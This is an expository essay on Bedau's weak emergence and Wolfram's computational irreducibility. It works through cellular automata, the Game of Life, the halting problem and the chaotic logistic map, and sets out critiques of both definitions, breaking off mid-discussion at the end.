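# Weak emergence and computational irreducibility as limits on predicting complex systems

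## Rules, simulation and prediction

Weak emergence and computational irreducibility are two ideas about the limits of prediction. Both concern systems whose rules are simple and fully known, but whose later states nobody knows how to find except by applying the rules step by step. The philosopher Mark Bedau calls a large-scale outcome weakly emergent if it can be derived from a system's rule and circumstances only by simulation. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no computation can reach its outcome with substantially less work than the process itself takes. Both men draw many of their examples from tiny artificial worlds in which everything can be observed.

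People can fail to predict what a system will do even when they know its rule and its starting state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* entry gives an example. Students sit in the front row of a classroom. Each wears a hat to the next class if exactly one of her two immediate neighbours has a hat on now, and otherwise comes bareheaded. In the first class, only the student in the middle has a hat. The rule is easy to apply, but few people would guess that the successive rows, placed one under another, form triangles nested inside larger triangles. The entry quotes the social scientist Joshua Epstein on such cases: "macro-surprises despite complete micro-knowledge".

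A pendulum gives no such trouble. If somebody pulls it aside by a small distance A and lets go, its displacement after t seconds is

x(t) = A cos(ωt)

where ω, the angular frequency, depends on the length of the string and the strength of gravity. (The formula ignores friction and holds only for small swings.) For a string one metre long ω is about 3.13 radians per second. To find the bob after an hour, one multiplies ω by 3,600 and takes a cosine, and a question about the first second takes the same two operations. Someone without the formula could still get there by computing the force on the bob, moving it ahead by a thousandth of a second, computing the force again, and so on. An hour would then take 3.6 million rounds.

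Most of the vocabulary for this contrast comes from Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997). The *microdynamic* is the rule that fixes how the smallest parts of a system change from one step to the next. It is usually local, meaning that each part is affected only by the parts near it. A *macrostate* is a large-scale property that consists wholly of the states of the parts, such as the number of hats in the row. Interesting macrostates tend to average over the parts and lose detail. To *simulate* the system is to start from its initial state, apply the microdynamic repeatedly until the chosen step, and read off the macrostate. For a system of constant size, the work grows in proportion to the number of steps. A *shortcut*, such as the cosine, is any way to obtain the outcome with substantially less work than simulation.

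A surprising pattern can still have a shortcut. The hats have one, at least when the row is long enough that the pattern never reaches the ends. The number of students wearing hats t classes after the first is 2 raised to the number of 1s in t written in binary, so nobody needs to work through the classes in between. Seven is 111 in binary, so the seventh class after the first has eight hats. One thousand is 1111101000, with six 1s, so the thousandth has 64. This works because the rows reproduce Pascal's triangle, with a hat for every odd number and a bare head for every even one.

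### Two model systems

The row of students is a *cellular automaton*, a grid of cells whose states all change together, step by step, according to one local rule. John von Neumann devised the first in the mid-twentieth century, on a suggestion from his colleague Stanislaw Ulam, while trying to design a system that could copy itself. Each cell could be in one of 29 states. Later work has focused on much simpler automata.

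The best known is the Game of Life, which the Cambridge mathematician John Conway invented in 1970. It runs on a two-dimensional grid of square cells, each either live or dead, and each with eight neighbours, counting diagonals. The whole microdynamic is this:

- A dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its neighbours are live, and otherwise stays dead.
- A live cell stays live if two or three of its neighbours are live, and otherwise dies.

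Some patterns are easy to follow. A two-by-two block never changes, because each of its cells has three live neighbours and no dead cell beside it has more than two. A five-cell pattern called the glider reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal, so we can tell without running it that on an empty grid it will have moved 1,000 cells after 4,000 steps. Other patterns look no more complicated but are harder to follow. The R pentomino also has five live cells, but Bedau reports that it throws off gliders and debris for 1,103 steps before it settles down.

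The *elementary* cellular automata are simpler still. They have a single row of cells, two states (1 and 0), and a rule that determines each cell's new state from its current state and those of its two immediate neighbours. Three cells with two states each can form 2³ = 8 neighbourhoods. A rule assigns a new state to the middle cell for each of the eight, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram numbered the rules by listing the neighbourhoods from 111 down to 000, writing the new state under each, and reading the resulting eight digits as a binary number. The hat rule is 01011010, which is 90 in decimal.

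| Neighbourhood | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

These three tables look much alike but produce different behaviour. Wolfram (1984), in *Universality and Complexity in Cellular Automata*, ran a large sample of one-dimensional automata from random starting rows, sorted the results into four classes, and said how predictable he thought each class was. The examples below are elementary rules that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assigns to each class.

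| Class | Behaviour from a random start | Examples | What a prediction takes, in Wolfram's 1984 view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All cells end in the same state | Rule 254 | Nothing about the start, since almost every start ends the same way |
| 2 | Separate simple structures, fixed or repeating | Rules 4, 108 | The starting states of the cells in a limited region |
| 3 | Patterns that look random | Rules 30, 90 | The starting states of an ever wider region, and then (a conjecture) a simple algorithm |
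| 4 | Localized structures that move about and interact | Rules 54, 110 | Apparently as much work as simulating the automaton |

The classes rest on observation more than proof. Wolfram later recalled that he found them by looking at thousands of pictures and grouping them by general appearance, though he added that properties he measured afterwards matched the classes well. A few borderline rules fall into different classes under different definitions. His own assignments have also changed. In the 1984 paper he put all the elementary rules in the first three classes, but Rule 110 is now the standard example of the fourth. A rule's class is usually hard to determine from the rule itself. For some rules the table is enough to exclude the two higher classes, but in most cases, Wolfram writes, there is little choice except to run the automaton and see.

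### Universality, halting and cost

Class 4 attracted attention because its moving structures resemble signals, which can be used to build a computer. The standard definition of a computer is the Turing machine, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a head that moves along a tape of squares, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a finite table of instructions. Turing's thesis is that some such machine can do any calculation a person could do by following a mechanical procedure. A *universal* machine can read a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and then do what that machine would do. Similarly, a cellular automaton has *universality* if it can carry out any computation, given the right starting state. Conway proved this for Life. Streams of gliders serve as signals, and arrangements of "guns" that emit gliders and "eaters" that destroy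 them work as the logic gates AND, OR and NOT. Wolfram conjectured that Rule 110 was also universal, and Matthew Cook proved it some twenty years later. Even in a universal system, some starting states are easy to predict, such as an empty Life grid, which stays empty forever.

Universal systems are subject to the halting problem, the question whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Turing showed that no algorithm answers this correctly in every case. If one did, a programmer could use it to write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses the algorithm to determine whether that program would stop when run on its own text. D then runs for ever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. Run on its own text, D would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is a contradiction, so the algorithm cannot exist. Since Life can imitate any program, Bedau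 concludes that no algorithm can determine, for an arbitrary Life pattern, whether its behaviour will ever stabilize. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all patterns, but people can still settle particular ones, as they have for the block and the glider. It also concerns an unlimited future. Anyone can find out whether a certain cell will be live at step 1,000 by running 1,000 steps, and the only issue is how much work that takes.

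Computer scientists measure that work by counting elementary operations and seeing how the count grows with the size of the problem, here the number of steps n to be predicted. They write O(n²), "order n squared", for a count that stays below some fixed multiple of n² once n is large. The notation ignores fixed multiples, so it is the same for a machine ten times as fast. Counts like n² and n³ are *polynomial*. A count like 2ⁿ is *exponential*, and is already too large to carry out when n is in the hundreds.

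In an elementary automaton, the state of one cell at step n depends on three cells at step n − 1, five at step n − 2, and so on back to 2n + 1 cells in the starting row. Working forward from those cells takes 1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2n − 1) = n² updates, or a million for n = 1,000. In Life the region widens in two dimensions, so the number of updates is O(n³), or about 1.3 billion for n = 1,000. The formula for the number of hats needs only the binary digits of n, ten for a thousand and twenty for a million, so it takes O(log n) time.

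The size of a shortcut depends on whether one counts rounds of computation or total operations. A cellular automaton updates all its cells at once, so a machine with enough processors could simulate n steps in n rounds while still performing n² operations. If the outcome depends on all 2n + 1 starting cells, any shortcut must read them all and therefore needs at least order n operations. The hat formula needs fewer only because its starting row is a single hat.

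### Chaos and irreducibility

Computational irreducibility is different from chaos. A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially, so that a slight measurement error soon ruins a forecast. Irreducibility concerns how much computation is needed to predict a system even when its starting state is known perfectly. A system can be both chaotic and irreducible, but a chaotic system can also have an exact formula for its later states.

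The logistic map at its most chaotic setting shows this. It takes a number x between 0 and 1 and replaces it with

x′ = 4x(1 − x)

Multiplying out the steps gets nowhere, since the result after n steps is a polynomial of degree 2ⁿ, which means degree 1,024 after only ten. Trigonometry does better. Write the starting value as x₀ = sin²θ. Then 1 − x₀ = cos²θ, and because sin 2θ = 2 sin θ cos θ, the first step gives

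x₁ = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ)

Each step therefore doubles the angle, and after n steps

x_n = sin²(2ⁿθ), with θ = arcsin √x₀

Wolfram Science, the online edition of Wolfram's 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*, gives the same formula. It is exact and, like the pendulum's cosine, gives the result without computing the intermediate steps.

The map is still chaotic even though it has a formula, and writing the angle as θ = πu shows why. The function sin² repeats whenever its angle grows by π, so x_n depends only on the fractional part of 2ⁿu. As Wolfram notes, each step of the map then amounts to doubling u and keeping the fractional part. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and keeping only the fractional part removes the digit that crosses the point. After n steps the first n digits of u are gone, and x_n depends entirely on the digits that come after them.

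Each further step uses up about one more bit of the starting value. Someone who knows u to 30 binary digits, or about nine decimal places, can no longer predict the value by step 30. Knowing x₁₀₀₀ to ten bits requires about 1,010 binary digits of u, or some 304 decimal places, and the same number of digits of x₀, give or take a few. Two sequences whose starting values agree in their first digits stay close until those digits are used up, then diverge. No physical measurement is close to 304 decimal places. For someone who has the digits, however, the formula is a shortcut. Calculating step by step takes n multiplications of numbers up to about n digits long, so the work grows at least roughly as n². With fast methods of arithmetic, the work for the formula grows only a little faster than n.

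In *Iterated Maps and the Chaos Phenomenon*, Wolfram also concludes from the shifting digits that a system of this kind generates no randomness of its own and only passes on whatever was in the digits of its starting value. The logistic map supports this when the starting value is simple. From x₀ = 3/4 it stays at 3/4, and from x₀ = 1/2 it goes to 1, then to 0, and remains there. Wolfram contrasts this with other maps whose results seem random in many respects even from very simple starting numbers. Sensitivity to small errors cannot explain the apparent randomness in those maps.

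Cellular automata can be hard to predict even when their starting state is known exactly. A pattern in the Game of Life starts as a finite list of live cells, which anyone can write down without error. Bedau accordingly treats chaos as one special source of weak emergence among others, and finds weak emergence throughout complex systems, whether or not they have the mechanisms that produce chaos. As far as he knew, the only way to learn the fate of the R pentomino was to let it run. A more exact measurement would lengthen the forecast for a chaotic system, but it would not help with the R pentomino, because the positions of its five cells are already known exactly.

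## Weak emergence: outcomes derivable only by simulation

Bedau built a definition of emergence on cases like the R pentomino, but the word is much older. Thorén and Gerlee (2010), in *Weak Emergence and Complexity*, trace the idea to British thinkers including John Stuart Mill and C. D. Broad, who held that a whole can have properties nobody could work out from its parts. Chemistry was a favourite example. They thought a chemist could observe a compound's properties and record them as a law of nature, but could not have predicted them from any amount of knowledge about the atoms. The idea fell out of favour from the 1930s, and people often attribute this to the quantum-mechanical explanation of chemical bonds.

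### Dependence and autonomy

Bedau's examples of apparent emergence are a tornado, a mind and a living organism. He thinks they share two hallmarks. An emergent phenomenon consists of and arises from underlying processes, yet it is somehow autonomous from them. He admits that both hallmarks are vague. They are also in tension, since a tornado is nothing but moving air and water, and it is hard to see how it could be autonomous from them. He therefore looks for a kind of autonomy compatible with complete dependence on the parts.

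In 1994, the philosopher Timothy O'Connor proposed a more ambitious account, in which a property of a whole is emergent if it meets four conditions. The property *supervenes* on the parts, meaning that the whole cannot differ in this property unless the parts differ in some way. No part has the property, and it is more than an arrangement of the parts. It also directly influences what the parts do, which philosophers call downward causation. Bedau calls this strong emergence and traces all his objections to the last condition. He grants that such a power is logically possible but finds it "uncomfortably like magic", since by definition it cannot come from the powers of the parts added together. He also thinks science has no use for it. He notes that its defenders all cite the same few papers, by Polanyi on embryos and Sperry on consciousness, most of them about 25 years old when he wrote.

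That last point is only an argument from missing evidence, and Bedau claims no more for it. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* (2002), he says we should accept strong emergence if good evidence for it turns up, and allows that consciousness might be a case. Weak emergence covers only what someone could in principle derive from the parts.

### The definition clause by clause

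Bedau's 1997 definition applies to a system S whose parts change according to a microdynamic D. Under this definition, a macrostate P of S is weakly emergent if and only if P "can be derived from D and S's ...".

The *system* can be anything made of smaller parts, and the parts may change over time, as when cars enter and leave a traffic jam. A *macrostate* must consist wholly of the states of the parts, which excludes O'Connor's extra powers from the start.

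*External conditions* are whatever affects the parts from outside. Life is closed and deterministic, so its only external condition is the starting pattern. In an open system, external conditions also include everything that enters or leaves. If the microdynamic involves chance, every chance outcome counts as an external condition too. A random system's behavior can therefore be derivable without being forecastable, because deriving it requires a complete list of the chance outcomes, which nobody could have in advance.

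Deriving P *by simulation* means running the system step by step, feeding in the other external conditions as they arise. The phrase "can be derived" distinguishes weak emergence from strong emergence, and "but only by simulation" distinguishes it from what philosophers call *resultant* properties, which follow easily from the properties of the parts. In Bedau's example, no single point on a circle is circular, but anyone who knows that all the points are the same distance from a centre can conclude at once that they form a circle.

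Broad and others had earlier defined emergent properties as those that nobody could predict even from complete knowledge of the parts. Weakly emergent macrostates do not meet that definition, because anyone with that knowledge and enough time can predict them with certainty. Bedau concedes this but thinks he has kept the spirit of the older view, since the prediction consists of watching the system unfold step by step. He mentions that some people would not call this prediction.

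The definition also applies to one macrostate of a system at a time, so the same system can have some macrostates that are weakly emergent and others that are easy to derive.

### Examples from Life

Bedau asks whether the number of live cells in the R pentomino grows without limit. Some patterns do grow forever, such as a glider gun, which adds five live cells each time it releases a glider, and the gliders travel away undisturbed. The R pentomino also releases gliders, so it would grow forever too if it never stopped, but we can't tell from its five cells whether it will stop. When people ran it, it stopped after 1,103 steps, leaving debris that just fits into a region of 51 by 109 cells.

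His second example is a property he calls G, which a starting pattern has if it quickly produces a glider. To make this precise, he suggests counting a glider that appears within 100 steps and survives at least twelve. Some patterns obviously lack G, including an empty grid, a lone block, and an infinite grid whose left half is live and right half is dead. All the rows of that divided grid start out identical and the rule treats them alike, so they always match one another and no glider can form. A lone glider obviously has G. For most patterns there is no such argument. Of two random patterns he shows, one had produced no glider after 115 steps, and in the other a glider was emerging by step 26.

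Although G is hard to determine for a given pattern, it obeys a statistical law. Bedau reports that most random patterns quickly produce a glider, so one can run many of them and write the result as

prob(X is G) = k

where X is a random starting pattern and k is the fraction that had the property. He gives no value for k, but measuring it is easy. With 10,000 independent runs the standard error is at most half a percentage point. (The size of the starting patch and the density of live cells have to be fixed first, since an infinite random grid would almost certainly contain a glider somewhere.) Someone who knows k can say how likely a new pattern is to produce a glider, but still has to run the pattern to find out whether it does.

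Because Life is a very simple system, Bedau adds a model by the physicist Norman Packard that is closer to what researchers in artificial life study. Simple agents move about a grid looking for food, guided by genes that mutate when they reproduce. Earlier work with fixed mutation rates had found that the population did best just below a transition, at rates of roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, between a gene pool that hardly changes and a disordered one. Bedau and a colleague then gave each agent an extra gene that set its own mutation rate. The rates fell until they clustered around the transition, and the population gathered food more efficiently. At step 333,333 of one run, they scrambled every agent's behavioural genes. The average mutation rate rose sharply, then fell again as the population recovered. This pattern isn't written into the program, and Bedau holds that nobody could have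 derived it without running the model.

### What "only" means, and whether anyone can prove it

For Bedau, an outcome is derivable "only by simulation" if no shortcut exists, including one that nobody has found yet. He imagines a calculator like the intelligence that Pierre-Simon Laplace described, which could compute the whole future of the universe. She would be far faster than any human, but she would still have to work through the steps to learn the fate of the R pentomino. Bedau later wrote that if a genius on the level of Newton discovered a shortcut for a macrostate we had considered weakly emergent, we would learn that it never had been.

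This makes the definition objective but hard to apply. Running the R pentomino shows that simulation is enough to find the outcome. Showing that the outcome is weakly emergent also requires showing that no shortcut exists. Bedau admits that he knows of no proof of this for the R pentomino or for glider spawning, and that there may not be one. He replies that a great many claims about weak emergence have good empirical support without a proof.

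The reply is reasonable. Computer scientists also believe that many problems are hard without having proved it, largely because so many people have looked for fast methods and failed. But this kind of evidence is weaker for a single pattern that few people have tried to analyse. The rows of hats also seem to require working through them, until one notices Pascal's triangle. The halting theorem doesn't help with the R pentomino either, because it only rules out a single method that works for all patterns.

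Single cases raise a further difficulty. Once somebody has run the R pentomino, the answer can be written on a card and read without any simulation. It seems right to reply that the card is not a derivation from the rule, and that whoever wrote it had to run the pattern. But this suggests that a claim about shortcuts is more informative when it covers a family of starting states and ever longer times, so that no card could hold all the answers.

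In *Emergence Made Ontological?*, Huneman (2008) uses a result about such a family to argue that the limit is objective. Samuel Buss, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis studied collections of small machines that all receive the same signal, 0 or 1, at each step. The signal depends on how many machines are in each state. If the rule for the signal treats all states alike, a computer can predict the collection in polynomial time. If the rule may single out particular states, the prediction problem is *PSPACE-complete*, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. In that case, Buss and his colleagues write, "there seems to be no better prediction method other than simulation".

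Huneman concludes that even a being with unlimited mental powers would find a real difference between the two kinds of rule. This conclusion relies on the assumption that PSPACE-complete problems have no polynomial-time solution, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. The result also concerns the hardest cases in the family, so it does not establish how hard any one machine is to predict. It is better evidence than a long run of failures, but it does not supply the missing proof for the R pentomino.

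### Macro-level causes and explanations

The 2002 paper distinguishes three kinds of emergence. A property is *nominally* emergent if it is the kind of property that a whole can have but its parts cannot, such as the transparency of a cup of water. Weak and strong emergence each add a condition. Bedau compares Life with four other rules on the same grid to show what weak emergence adds.

| Rule | A dead cell becomes live if | A live cell stays live if | Behaviour he reports |
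|---|---|---|---|
| All Life | Always | Always | Every cell is live after one step |
| Spreading Life | At least one neighbour is live | Always | A growing square around each starting cell |
| 3-3 Life | Exactly three neighbours are live | Exactly three neighbours are live | Quick collapse to a few fixed or repeating patches |
| 2-2 Life | Exactly two neighbours are live | Exactly two neighbours are live | Disorderly growth from nearly every start |
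| Game of Life | Exactly three neighbours are live | Two or three neighbours are live | No typical outcome |

The first two rules have no weakly emergent behaviour. Under Spreading Life, a cell is live at step t exactly when some cell no more than t rows and t columns away was live at the start. A single live cell therefore becomes a square of (2t + 1)² live cells, or 4,004,001 after a thousand steps, and nobody needs to compute the steps in between.

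The next two are less clear. Anyone who has watched a few runs of 3-3 Life can predict that the next one will collapse, but Bedau knows no way except simulation to find out exactly which patches will remain. He says that even the absence of unlimited growth is weakly emergent in 3-3 Life, because people learned the law of collapse by observing runs rather than deriving it from the rule. By his own standard this verdict is provisional, because a proof of the law directly from the rule would show that the absence of growth had never been weakly emergent.

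He then returns to downward causation. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim had argued that there is something circular about a whole that acts on the parts it depends on. Kim also thought that the whole would have no causal role, since the parts already have sufficient causes among themselves. Bedau replies with the example of a glider gun that fires every 46 steps. A certain cell in the path of the gliders comes alive when a glider reaches it, stays alive for three more steps, and is then dead for 42. The gun causes this pattern, so a large-scale object affects a single cell. This breaks no rules, because the gun is a collection of cells and affects that cell through a chain of cells, each influencing the next. Nor is it circular, because the gun acts on the cell's later states and not on the conditions that produced the gun. He compares this to the ordinary case of a wave that knocks down a sandcastle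 and moves a particular grain of sand.

Bedau thinks that for some weakly emergent phenomena, the history of the individual parts explains everything and large-scale descriptions are merely convenient. For example, a heap of debris might happen to send out six evenly spaced gliders, and the only explanation would be what each cell did. When a gun sends out six gliders, the stream can also be explained by the fact that guns always do this. Many different arrangements of cells are guns, and any of them would have produced a similar stream. Bedau makes the same point about a transit strike that causes a traffic jam. Tracing how each car came to block the one behind leaves out that the strike had pushed traffic above a critical density, so other cars would have jammed too. He concludes that such regularities show a real large-scale structure in the world, which bears on the wider question of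 whether weak emergence depends on the observer.

The gun returns to its starting state every 46 steps and the debris does not. This is a better reason to treat them differently than the claim that any arrangement would fire gliders as long as it was still a gun. That claim is trivially true, and one could say the same of the debris as long as it stayed the sort that emits six gliders. But the gun's repetition also gives us a shortcut. After simulating one cycle, we can say when it will release its thousandth glider without simulating the other 999 cycles.

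### Where simulation ends

Long division and proofs in geometry proceed step by step, as simulations do. Bedau distinguishes simulation from such derivations by saying that it follows the local interactions of the parts, adds up their effects across the whole system, and repeats this for each moment of time. In *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, Bedau (2008) calls this "crawling the causal web".

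The parts and moments are clear in Life, but in most scientific simulations somebody has to choose them. A model of a financial market may treat each investor as a part, while a model of one investor's brain treats her neurons as parts. The requirement to go through time step by step limits this choice. It rules out cutting a system in half, using a formula for each half, and calling the result a simulation with two parts, since a formula can jump straight to any moment. But the time step is also a choice when a system changes continuously. An hour of the pendulum's motion took 3.6 million rounds at a thousandth of a second each, and would take 36,000 at a tenth of a second, with some loss of accuracy. Bedau accepts that weak emergence is relative to a choice of levels, though he thinks the right choice is usually obvious.

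Even for the R pentomino, the derivation needs proof as well as simulation. People skip the empty regions of the infinite grid because they can prove that a dead cell with only dead neighbours stays dead. More importantly, 1,103 steps of simulation show only what the pattern is like at step 1,103. It then consists of 116 live cells, which form some fixed patterns, four rows of three cells that flip between vertical and horizontal, and six gliders moving away. To conclude that it never grows again, one has to prove that the fixed patterns stay fixed, that the rows keep flipping, and that the gliders never hit anything. No simulation could replace this proof, because it covers an infinite future. "Only by simulation" therefore has to mean that every derivation includes a long stretch of simulation. If it meant "by simulation and nothing else", the limit on the R pentomino's growth would not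 be weakly emergent.

Bedau says that a sharp line between emergent and resultant properties is an oversimplification, and that properties range from those people could in principle derive without simulation to those that would need an infinite one. In 2008 he takes no position on how to measure the amount of simulation, but he credits the philosopher Paul Hovda with the most precise definition he knows of. Hovda measures how much simulation it takes to derive a fact. If we count steps, the permanence of a block takes one, since a pattern that is unchanged after one step will never change. The path of a glider takes four steps, the gun's stream takes 46, and the fate of the R pentomino takes 1,103 as far as anyone knows.

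This way of handling the boundary is attractive because we no longer have to decide whether the gun is "really" weakly emergent. However, the amount of simulation a derivation needs depends on what else it may use. The short argument about the block uses mathematical induction, the principle that if something holds at the start and carries over from each step to the next, it holds at every step. Without induction, the obvious way to prove that a block is still there after a million steps is to go through all of them. Stronger systems of logic can shorten other proofs too, and Kurt Gödel observed in 1936 that there is no computable limit to how much. A ranking of facts by how emergent they are could therefore change with the system of derivation, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the "only" in "derivable only by simulation" doesn't depend on us.

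Bedau's 2008 paper also restates the definition in terms of explanation. A macro property is weakly emergent if its explanation is *incompressible*, meaning that no shortcut explanation exists that is "true, complete, accurate, and can avoid crawling the causal web". Thorén and Gerlee, who quote this passage, object that the demand is too strict. If a complete explanation must include every event at the level of the parts, only the full history of the parts qualifies, for any system. The pendulum would then count as weakly emergent, because the cosine leaves out how the bob got from one place to another.

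Thorén and Gerlee think it is more promising to look at how the work grows as one predicts further ahead. Bedau made a similar point in 1997, quoting with approval the view of the physicist James Crutchfield and colleagues that the effort is roughly proportional to how far ahead one wants to see. This version also excludes the pendulum, since predicting its position an hour ahead takes no more work than predicting it a second ahead. It brings weak emergence very close to Wolfram's computational irreducibility, and the 2002 paper treats the two as the same.

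### Does the definition admit too much?

A definition of emergence that covers nearly everything would not be very useful. Whether the R pentomino has an odd number of live cells at step 700 may well be derivable only by simulation, but nobody would call that an emergent phenomenon in conversation. Bedau considers a more ordinary case, a knife's ability to slice bread. This ability might be weakly emergent relative to the knife's molecules, although O'Connor had said that emergence theorists do not have such abilities in mind.

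Bedau accepts these cases. He writes that weak emergence is "the rule rather than the exception" and that most instances are of no interest, so scientists who study complex systems have to find the few weakly emergent macrostates that matter. Some object that anything derivable from its parts should not be called emergent. He answers that scientists already use the word for such things, and that his concept has both hallmarks of emergence. This is a fair defence of the terminology. But the concept is so broad that even a knife may qualify, so we learn very little about what makes a tornado or a mind remarkable by calling it weakly emergent.

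Epstein raised a related problem about models of societies, which Huneman discusses. A full description of a bee includes how it behaves towards other bees, so a model that gets this right and includes enough bees will produce the hive. This contradicts the common claim that no description of the individual bee explains the hive. It also seems to follow that either nothing in such a model is emergent, because the rules generate everything, or everything is. Huneman answers by distinguishing two senses of "deduce". One can always deduce the final state by letting all the agents act, but only sometimes from earlier states of the whole without doing so. He calls an outcome "emergent" only when this second kind of deduction fails.

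Huneman also changes what "emergence" applies to. Most philosophers define it by comparing the properties of a whole with those of its parts. He thinks this counts far too many properties as emergent, because almost no property except mass is just the sum of the parts' properties. Huneman instead calls a process emergent when no computation can compress it, and a pattern emergent only when it is the outcome of such a process. If a row of alternating 1s and 0s swaps places at every step, one can find the row at step n by checking whether n is odd or even, so nothing here is emergent. The same blinking pattern may be emergent when it appears at the end of a long simulation of people who imitate their neighbours, though a photograph of it would not be.

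This still leaves processes whose outcomes look like noise. They may be as hard to compress as any, but Huneman agrees that calling them emergent would make the term too broad. He proposes to exclude many of them with filters that Crutchfield and others developed for cellular automata. The filters remove any regular background, leaving the boundaries and moving particles visible. In some automata, filtering reveals a clear structure of interacting particles, but in Rule 22 with a random start, nothing stands out.

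*Strengthening Weak Emergence* has a similar aim. It argues that weakly emergent macrostates must be algorithmically compressible as well as underivable, meaning that a short program can generate them. The debris of the R pentomino would meet this condition, since a list of a few kinds of object and their positions is much shorter than a map of every cell. But if only the program's length counts, every later state of the R pentomino is compressible, however messy it looks, because the rule, the five starting cells and the number of steps make a very short program. Excluding the messy states would require counting the program's running time as well.

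Thorén and Gerlee worry that the definition may exclude too much. The systems that people most want to call emergent have large-scale regularities. Gliders move along diagonals, and one can roughly predict what an ant will do from its role in the colony. Such regularities allow predictions without simulating the parts, so they look like the shortcuts that weak emergence rules out. If they are, the definition fits only systems with no large-scale order, which are mostly chaotic and of little interest here. They suggest that weak emergence should instead concern whether one can derive the large-scale rules themselves from the microdynamic.

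Their suggestion would not help with gliders, since four steps of simulation are enough to derive the rule for how a glider moves. But the definition applies to one macrostate at a time, which weakens the objection. A system can have shortcuts for some macrostates and, as far as anyone knows, none for others. Each glider that leaves the R pentomino follows a simple rule as long as nothing is in its way, but we cannot use that rule to work out how many gliders there will be or when the last one will leave.

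## Computational irreducibility: Wolfram's claim and its formal definitions

Bedau's definition applies to one macrostate at a time. Wolfram had already made a broader claim about whole processes and how common irreducible ones are. In 1984 he limited the claim to class 4 automata, saying that predicting them apparently takes as much work as simulating them. *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (Wolfram 1985) extended it to physics, and *A New Kind of Science* (2002) derived it from a general principle about computation.

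Wolfram's 1985 argument starts from the successes of physics. For example, astronomers can predict the orbit of a gas planet from a few equations without following its molecules. Wolfram thinks such shortcuts are possible when the calculation is more sophisticated than any computation the system can perform. But every calculation needs a computer, which is also a physical system. If the system under study is a universal computer, the physicist's machine is no more sophisticated than it is, so Wolfram concludes that no shortcut is possible.

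This would matter little if universal computers were rare in nature. Wolfram's physical examples were electric circuits, networks of chemical reactions and gases of hard spheres bouncing among obstacles, but he called the known constructions arcane. He nonetheless argued that irreducibility is common and that "computational reducibility may well be the exception rather than the rule". His 2002 book turned this into the *principle of computational equivalence*, which holds that almost all processes whose behaviour is not obviously simple carry out computations of equivalent sophistication. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, restates its main part as the conjecture that any process that does not settle into a constant or oscillating pattern is a universal computer. That wording is slightly too broad, because the row of hats neither settles nor oscillates but still has a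 formula. Nested patterns therefore have to count as simple too.

### From equal sophistication to no shortcut

Much of Wolfram's claim is conjecture. He expected that no physical system can compute more than a universal computer can, provided that space has finitely many dimensions, holds a finite density of information and transmits it at a finite rate. He suspected that class 4 automata are generally universal. He also expected most class 3 automata to be irreducible even if they are not universal, because a system that cannot perform every computation may still perform some that have no shortcut. Tabatabaei Ghomi points out that mathematicians have proved universality for only a few automata, and that extending the principle from automata to natural processes is a further step.

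Even if all these conjectures are true, a system as sophisticated as any predictor could still be slower than some predictors. Universality concerns what a system can compute given enough time. A universal automaton may need thousands of steps to imitate one step of an ordinary computer, and a machine that does the same calculation directly will then finish long before it.

The argument Turing used for the halting problem closes part of the gap. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, describe a version by the physicist Seth Lloyd. Suppose a program could work out what any decision-making machine will decide, and always finish before the machine does. Someone could then build a machine that runs this program on its own description, waits for the answer and does the opposite. The prediction would be wrong, so no such program exists. Zwirn and Delahaye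 (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, draw a related conclusion from a standard theorem that some functions take more time to compute than others. Nobody can speed up a universal Turing machine in general by more than a factor that grows very slowly with the size of the input.

These results are proofs, but like the halting theorem, they do not rule out a shortcut in a particular case, such as Rule 110 started from a single live cell. Wolfram's claim also covers such cases, but he offers no proof for them.

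### Three ways to count bacteria

In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram writes that predicting an irreducible system takes "as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself". Tabatabaei Ghomi objects that this is ambiguous, and uses a colony of bacteria to show why. It starts with one bacterium. In each generation every bacterium divides in two, and none dies. Three programs can find the size of the colony after n generations:

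- Program A goes through the generations and adds one for each bacterium present. It performs 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 additions.
- Program B doubles the total once per generation, so it performs n doublings.
- Program C calculates 2ⁿ by repeated squaring, which takes a number of multiplications proportional to log n.

For 20 generations, A performs 1,048,575 additions and B performs 20 doublings. C needs five multiplications, because it can go from 2 to 4, 16, 32, 1,024 and then 1,048,576. (Four of these are squarings, and the step from 16 to 32 is a doubling.)

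Which program has as many steps as the colony depends on what we count as a step. If we count every division, the colony works like A, and B is a shortcut. But all the bacteria in a generation divide at about the same time, so we could count each generation as one step instead. Then the colony works like B, and only C is a shortcut.

One way to make the claim precise is to call a process irreducible when no closed formula gives its result, a reading Tabatabaei Ghomi attributes to the mathematician Rudy Rucker. A closed formula is an expression such as 2ⁿ, which one can evaluate without going through the generations. But even if there were no such formula for the bacteria, B would still give the answer with far less work than A, so the lack of a formula does not make a process unpredictable. Having a formula does not make a process predictable in practice either, since some formulas for the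 nth prime number take much longer to evaluate than listing the primes. Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, adds that "formula" has no precise meaning until somebody specifies which operations it may contain.

Another reading equates irreducibility with undecidability. Tabatabaei Ghomi thinks this is closest to what Wolfram presents, because the principle of computational equivalence implies that complicated processes are universal and therefore subject to the halting problem. However, the halting problem is irrelevant to how much work it takes to compute a fixed number of steps, and several methods together might still cover a broad range of cases.

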